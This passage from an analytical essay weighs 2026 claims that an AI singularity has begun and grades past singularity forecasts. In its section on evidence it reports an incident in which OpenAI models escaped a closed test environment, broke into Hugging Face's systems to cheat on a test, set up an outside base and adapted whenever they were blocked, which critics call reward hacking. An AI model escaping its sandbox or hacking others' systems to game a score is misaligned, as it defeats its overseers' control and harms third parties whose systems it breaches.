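Both comparisons show that Altman either was not using the word in Good's sense or was not using it carefully. He did not necessarily contradict himself, because in the gradual sense used in his essay, the singularity can begin years before AI does most of the research. Even when two statements conflict, that shows only that one of them is wrong, and the wrong one could be the forecast for 2028.

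Musk's claims have a different problem, which is that he has kept making them while the technology changed greatly. Marcus traces similar remarks by him to 2017, 2025 and January 2026, so listeners can learn little from them about any one of those years.

Huang's two statements are compatible if AGI is only a milestone on the way to a singularity, as writers on the subject usually assume. But if machines already match people across most intellectual work, they should be able to do much of the work of AI research, and Huang would have to explain why the resulting feedback stays weak. He could reasonably answer that computing power limits it or that his AGI is less capable than the term usually means.

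Amodei's claim fits what his company has published. In its June account, Anthropic reported rapid gains from AI in its own research, but also said that its models lag well behind in choosing their own goals and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Hassabis's remark fits his position too. Marcus calls "foothills" the safer word, and it is safer largely because it leaves open how far away the singularity is, so no observation in the next few years could show that Hassabis was mistaken.

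### What evidence do they offer?

#### The attack on Hugging Face

Musk's July post was a reply to another user's post about recent advances. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that those advances included the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman, and cited the attack as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

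Marcus answers that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that the company had switched off its usual safeguards for it, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the escape. These points are fair, but the details support Barrat more than Marcus allows. According to Shivam's summary of Hugging Face's investigation, the attackers carried out about 17,600 actions over several days, set up a base outside OpenAI's systems and changed their approach whenever something blocked them. Being able to switch a system off is of limited use until someone notices what it is doing. However, OpenAI did regain control, and losing track of some agents for a few days is much less serious than the permanent loss of control that people fear from a singularity.

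Other critics say the models lacked aims of their own. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI "setting its own goals and intents" and being able to sustain itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the attack *reward hacking*, meaning that the models used unwanted methods to pursue the high score they had been told to get. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said more generally that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives.

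They are probably right about the attack, but most definitions of the singularity don't require a machine to have wants of its own. Good's ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine simply because someone asked it to. The attack also shows that a system can do serious damage while pursuing a goal people gave it, so the absence of wants is less reassuring than it sounds.

The attack is good evidence that models had become skilled and persistent at hacking, but only indirect evidence about whether they could build better models, which is the more basic question for an intelligence explosion.

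#### Discoveries and faster releases

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk also had in mind AI's solutions to mathematical problems that people had not solved. In July, for instance, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Once others had checked the counterexample, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said it was "a big day".

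Clark's lecture relies mostly on the same kind of evidence. His examples include open problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed with AI, drug candidates, and models that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He stresses that most of these uses share the same underlying technology, which supports his view that progress in AI may spread to many sciences. But a list of striking discoveries doesn't yet show that any science is moving faster, because it gives no earlier rate of discovery for comparison. Clark himself notes that research productivity has been falling for half a century, so AI would first have to reverse that decline.

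Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the general point in one sentence: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

Altman's supporters also cite how quickly companies release new models. Shivam repeats Forbes's figures for Anthropic, whose gaps between successive leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before, which is the pattern of Chalmers's speed explosion. Had it continued, the next gap would have lasted about 29 days, and infinitely many models would have been released within seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026, so the shortening had nearly stopped, perhaps because training and testing a model takes a minimum amount of time. A company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller, so the dates are weak evidence in either direction.

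#### Experiments on AI research

Anthropic has published two results that bear more directly on self-improvement. On an internal test of speeding up training code, its Mythos Preview model achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. On an open-ended AI safety problem, a group of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

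These are better evidence than hacks or release dates because the task is part of AI research and the results can be compared with a human's, but both have limits. Code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very wasteful to begin with, and the code companies use for their largest training runs is much less wasteful. AlphaEvolve's real improvement to Gemini's training saved 1%. In the safety experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says its models are still weak at that part of research.

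Bostrom therefore spoke of the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He says current AI lacks *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. The Week quotes him comparing work with current AI to having a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Agents can keep notes, as those on Moltbook did, but notes are a poor substitute for the skill a researcher builds up over years.

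### What do the speakers gain?

All the executives have a financial interest in being believed. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke, as was Anthropic when Clark spoke. In the same interview, Altman called the visions of some rival companies "quite terrifying" and presented the future as a choice between liberty and "AI authoritarianism", with OpenAI on the side of liberty. Musk owns a competing AI company. Huang sells the chips that all these companies need, and his two statements of 2026 suit his interest in having customers think AI is extremely capable and governments think it is not dangerous enough to restrict.

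IBTimes UK reports that critics on X accused Altman of selling superintelligence and fear at the same time. It also reports that Marcus had earlier compared Altman's promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, the disgraced founder of the blood-testing company Theranos.

An interest of this kind justifies giving a statement less weight. If an executive would say that the singularity had begun whether or not it had, his saying so should make listeners think the claim neither more nor less likely. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that people who expect superintelligence soon should not be dismissed as charlatans, because many well-informed people share that expectation, including pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records. He separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. It is sensible to treat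 claims from people with a stake in them the same way, since a reader can accept the direction and still doubt the speed and scale.

Some of the same people have also said things that seem to go against their interests. In September, Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Huang and President Trump did not. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research began to compound too fast. Such requests would be strange if their only purpose were to raise the companies' value.

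A sceptic can reply that a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and that a general slowdown would benefit whoever is ahead. The request also required little sacrifice as long as nobody acted on it, and KSL points out that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, offers the more charitable explanation that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" even when all agree that somebody should. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the requests are some evidence of sincere concern, but weaker evidence than a company stopping alone would be.

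Companies can also say too little for commercial reasons, which were part of why Anthropic redacted METR's report. The critics are not neutral either. Marcus has a public bet and a long-standing reputation as a sceptic to defend, and Barrat has spent years warning of the outcome he says has arrived. It is therefore better to consider the interests of everyone making a claim, and then to look for evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's word.

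### What METR's findings change

The closest thing to such evidence is METR's November assessment. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI, which weakens the accusation that talk of AI speeding up AI research was only marketing. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and a company that wanted only to impress investors would more likely have exaggerated it.

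Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should not have been so surprised, because people inside the laboratories had long said loudly that the situation was alarming. He has a point about Anthropic, but METR studied no other company, so its findings do little to support Altman or Musk, who in any case claimed much more than a doubling.

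Russell's argument becomes somewhat weaker. He took Altman's target of March 2028 as a sign of how little research AI was doing in 2026. If AI was already the main cause of faster progress at a rival, that target may have been too cautious. Russell's conclusion does not depend on the target, however, because people at Anthropic still directed the research.

Bostrom's description holds up well, because one would expect "first stirrings" to look like AI assisting human researchers. His point about continual learning needs qualifying. A doubling occurred without it, and METR saw nothing likely to halt further progress within a year, though it was not confident of this. Models may still need continual learning before they can run a long research programme by themselves.

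METR's findings do little to answer the remaining criticisms. A doubling is rapid progress, which Yampolskiy had already distinguished from a singularity. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, allowed that Altman's "gentler singularity" might be under way but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle, and one doubling is not such evidence. Marcus observed that companies cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehire people. His point concerns the wider economy, where AI can disappoint employers even while it speeds up work at the company that makes it. METR's results also cannot confirm Clark's claim, because they measure how fast one laboratory's models improve at well-specified tasks, while Clark's singularity requires science as a whole to speed up.

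## How have earlier dated predictions of a singularity turned out?

Good and Musk named dates by which machines would surpass people, and those dates have passed without it happening. Vinge's and Kurzweil's main dates have not yet arrived. Over the last two years, though, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### What makes a prediction gradable

One of Kurzweil's predictions has the date, threshold and agreed judge needed to grade it. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank how human the candidates seemed.

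In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. GPT-4.5 passed their version of the Turing test, but that result doesn't settle a bet based on two-hour interviews.

Most claims about the singularity lack at least one of the three parts. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" but gave no date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. He gives a date but no numerical probability, so if neither has happened by May 2027, he could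 fairly say that he never called it likely.

Economic figures are easier to check because government statisticians publish them. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark's October lecture included an extreme scenario in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of about 9% a year for four years. But this is a scenario, not a forecast, so Clark would not be wrong if it didn't happen.

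### The best-known dates

| Forecast | Condition | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1966 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine | End of the twentieth century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | People will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague to grade |
| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Right about 2005; open for 2030 |
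| Kurzweil | A machine reaches human-level intelligence and passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity, a profound transformation of human capability | 2045 | Open, but too vague to grade as it stands |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Failed |
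| Musk, March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Open, but too vague to grade as it stands |

Good's prediction failed, but one miss doesn't show that his probability was unreasonable, since a forecaster who gives many events a 55% chance should be wrong about 45% of them. Hope may also have influenced his forecast, as his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

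Vinge's thirty-year forecast is hard to grade because it was about having the means to create superhuman intelligence, and those means could exist before anyone used them. Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Checking this requires a unit of intelligence, and he relied on estimates of calculations per second. By that measure, a world with enough chips would have reached the Singularity regardless of what the chips were used for.

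Musk's forecast for 2025 can fairly be called a failure, although he never said how to test whether AI is "smarter" than a person. The smartest human can decide which research is worth doing, and people at Anthropic were still making most of those decisions in October 2026.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for particular years, so others can check his record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and of 2019 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a couple of years, which together make up 86%. He rated 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

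For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers grade predictions for 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. He later repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. Of the 46 people who volunteered, 34 returned grades and 24 graded the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

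| Who graded | Year predicted | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers could not decide about most of the remainder, and Kurzweil's own remainder was the 12% he called partly correct.

Part of the gap between the two gradings for 2009 arises because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions at different points, which can change the score a lot. For example, if a paragraph makes four independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, they score 70% on average when graded one by one, but the chance that all four are right is only 24%. One reader who insisted on every part being right gave Kurzweil 10–20%, where Armstrong's more lenient reading had given over 50%.

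Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested other causes. One commented that a sentence such as "people use X" might mean that everyone does, most people do or somebody does, so Kurzweil could choose the reading that suited him. Another pointed out that misunderstandings lower the score, because a misread prediction is close to a random claim about the future, and most random claims are false.

Kurzweil also had a reason to grade his own predictions generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* observes that his enterprises, which included nine-day executive courses at $15,000, depended on the credibility of his vision. The volunteers had no such stake, so their figures are more believable than his, though predictions worded this loosely can't be graded exactly.

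The drop in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 lists matters more for his open predictions than either score. Both lists come from the same book, so his accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and 2029 is ten years further. But many of the 2019 misses were related because they concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to make the other person seem present. One wrong guess about that technology made this group of predictions fail, and it has little bearing on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029.

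### Do experts predict AI better than other people?

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that the predicted dates varied widely, and that over the decades the most common prediction remained that it was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

That last finding, which many writers have repeated, rests on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in the public dataset. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and the dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. Their results on how widely the predictions varied, and on how common predictions of 15 to 25 years ahead were, do not depend on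 that column.

In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in detail, including Kurzweil's book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in a summer. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Forecasts from the last two years have also tested explicit models.

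### When forecasters expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Todd suggests that someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. His own 2025 article on AGI, which readers accused of repeating company hype, was also too cautious.

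In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, also said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, they expected that by the end of the year the best model would solve 88% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. The actual figure was 81%. The same forecasters expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of their actual revenue. It is therefore more accurate to say that forecasters underestimated the overall effect of AI than that they underestimated every measure.

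### How is "AI 2027" doing?

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the team was never confident about any particular year, although many news reports treated the scenario as a confident prediction.

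The AI 2027 scenario included many numerical predictions, so its writers could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on these measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

The single figure hides large differences:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
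- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the team's intended model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- **Help with AI research.** The speed-up from AI was well behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

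The choice of average also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. To their credit, they explain why they prefer the lower figures, although the higher ones would have made their predictions look better.

A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The critic put progress in AI's help with research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, at only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about research.

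Using estimates from METR's November report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. According to a Chinese news report on the update, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the team's reconstruction of *AI 2027* does not reach this speed until about April 2027. This measure had lagged furthest behind the scenario but was now about five months ahead of it.

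This reversal is only as reliable as the 1.7 figure, which depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Naam still finds the original scenario far too optimistic about the length of tasks agents complete in real research.

### The latest forecasts

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had already revised their forecasts several times. Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by that November. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The August forecasts in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were slightly earlier again. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but revisions of several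 years within months show that the earlier evidence had left the dates very uncertain.

The November update concerns a *superhuman AI researcher*. A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world without AI. The team used several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
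- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the team's full model many times, and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

The last method deserves the most caution. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed by November. When an outcome is that unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong in some way that the runs the team kept all share. The forecast also gets later if the team additionally requires runs to have had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

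METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives another reason for caution. It criticises an earlier version of the full model, which had 33 parameters, because changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. Its date of about 2032 predates METR's November findings about Anthropic, so that date may now be too late.

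Others have published forecasts for different milestones. The Decoder reported Clark's odds in May. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and a more capable general system. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AI will outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Milestone | Forecast | Who and when |
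|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AI that builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Clark, May 2026 |
| 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | METR, February 2026 |
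| "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread, since an AI could take over AI research and still be bad at legal work, but they don't explain the gap between Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such an AI would also meet the panel's definition of AGI, yet the panel's median date is two decades later. The panel answered before METR's report, but a doubling at one company would have to change its members' forecasts a great deal to close the gap.

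People who accept METR's findings also disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people expect superintelligence that year instead of treating it as a possibility. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says much faster gains are likely within a year or two. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that many readers merged. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

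These forecasts will be easier to grade than Good's, though not easy. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down in 2027, the condition attached to Lifland and colleagues' forecast fails, and nobody will learn whether it was right. AI systems can't yet settle the question by estimating what would have happened. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

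There is also no agreed judge of whether the forecast has come true. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out whether it needs them, so someone would have to infer the answer from internal records. METR has shown that outsiders can do this kind of work, but Mother Jones points out that company policy still determines whether they get access.
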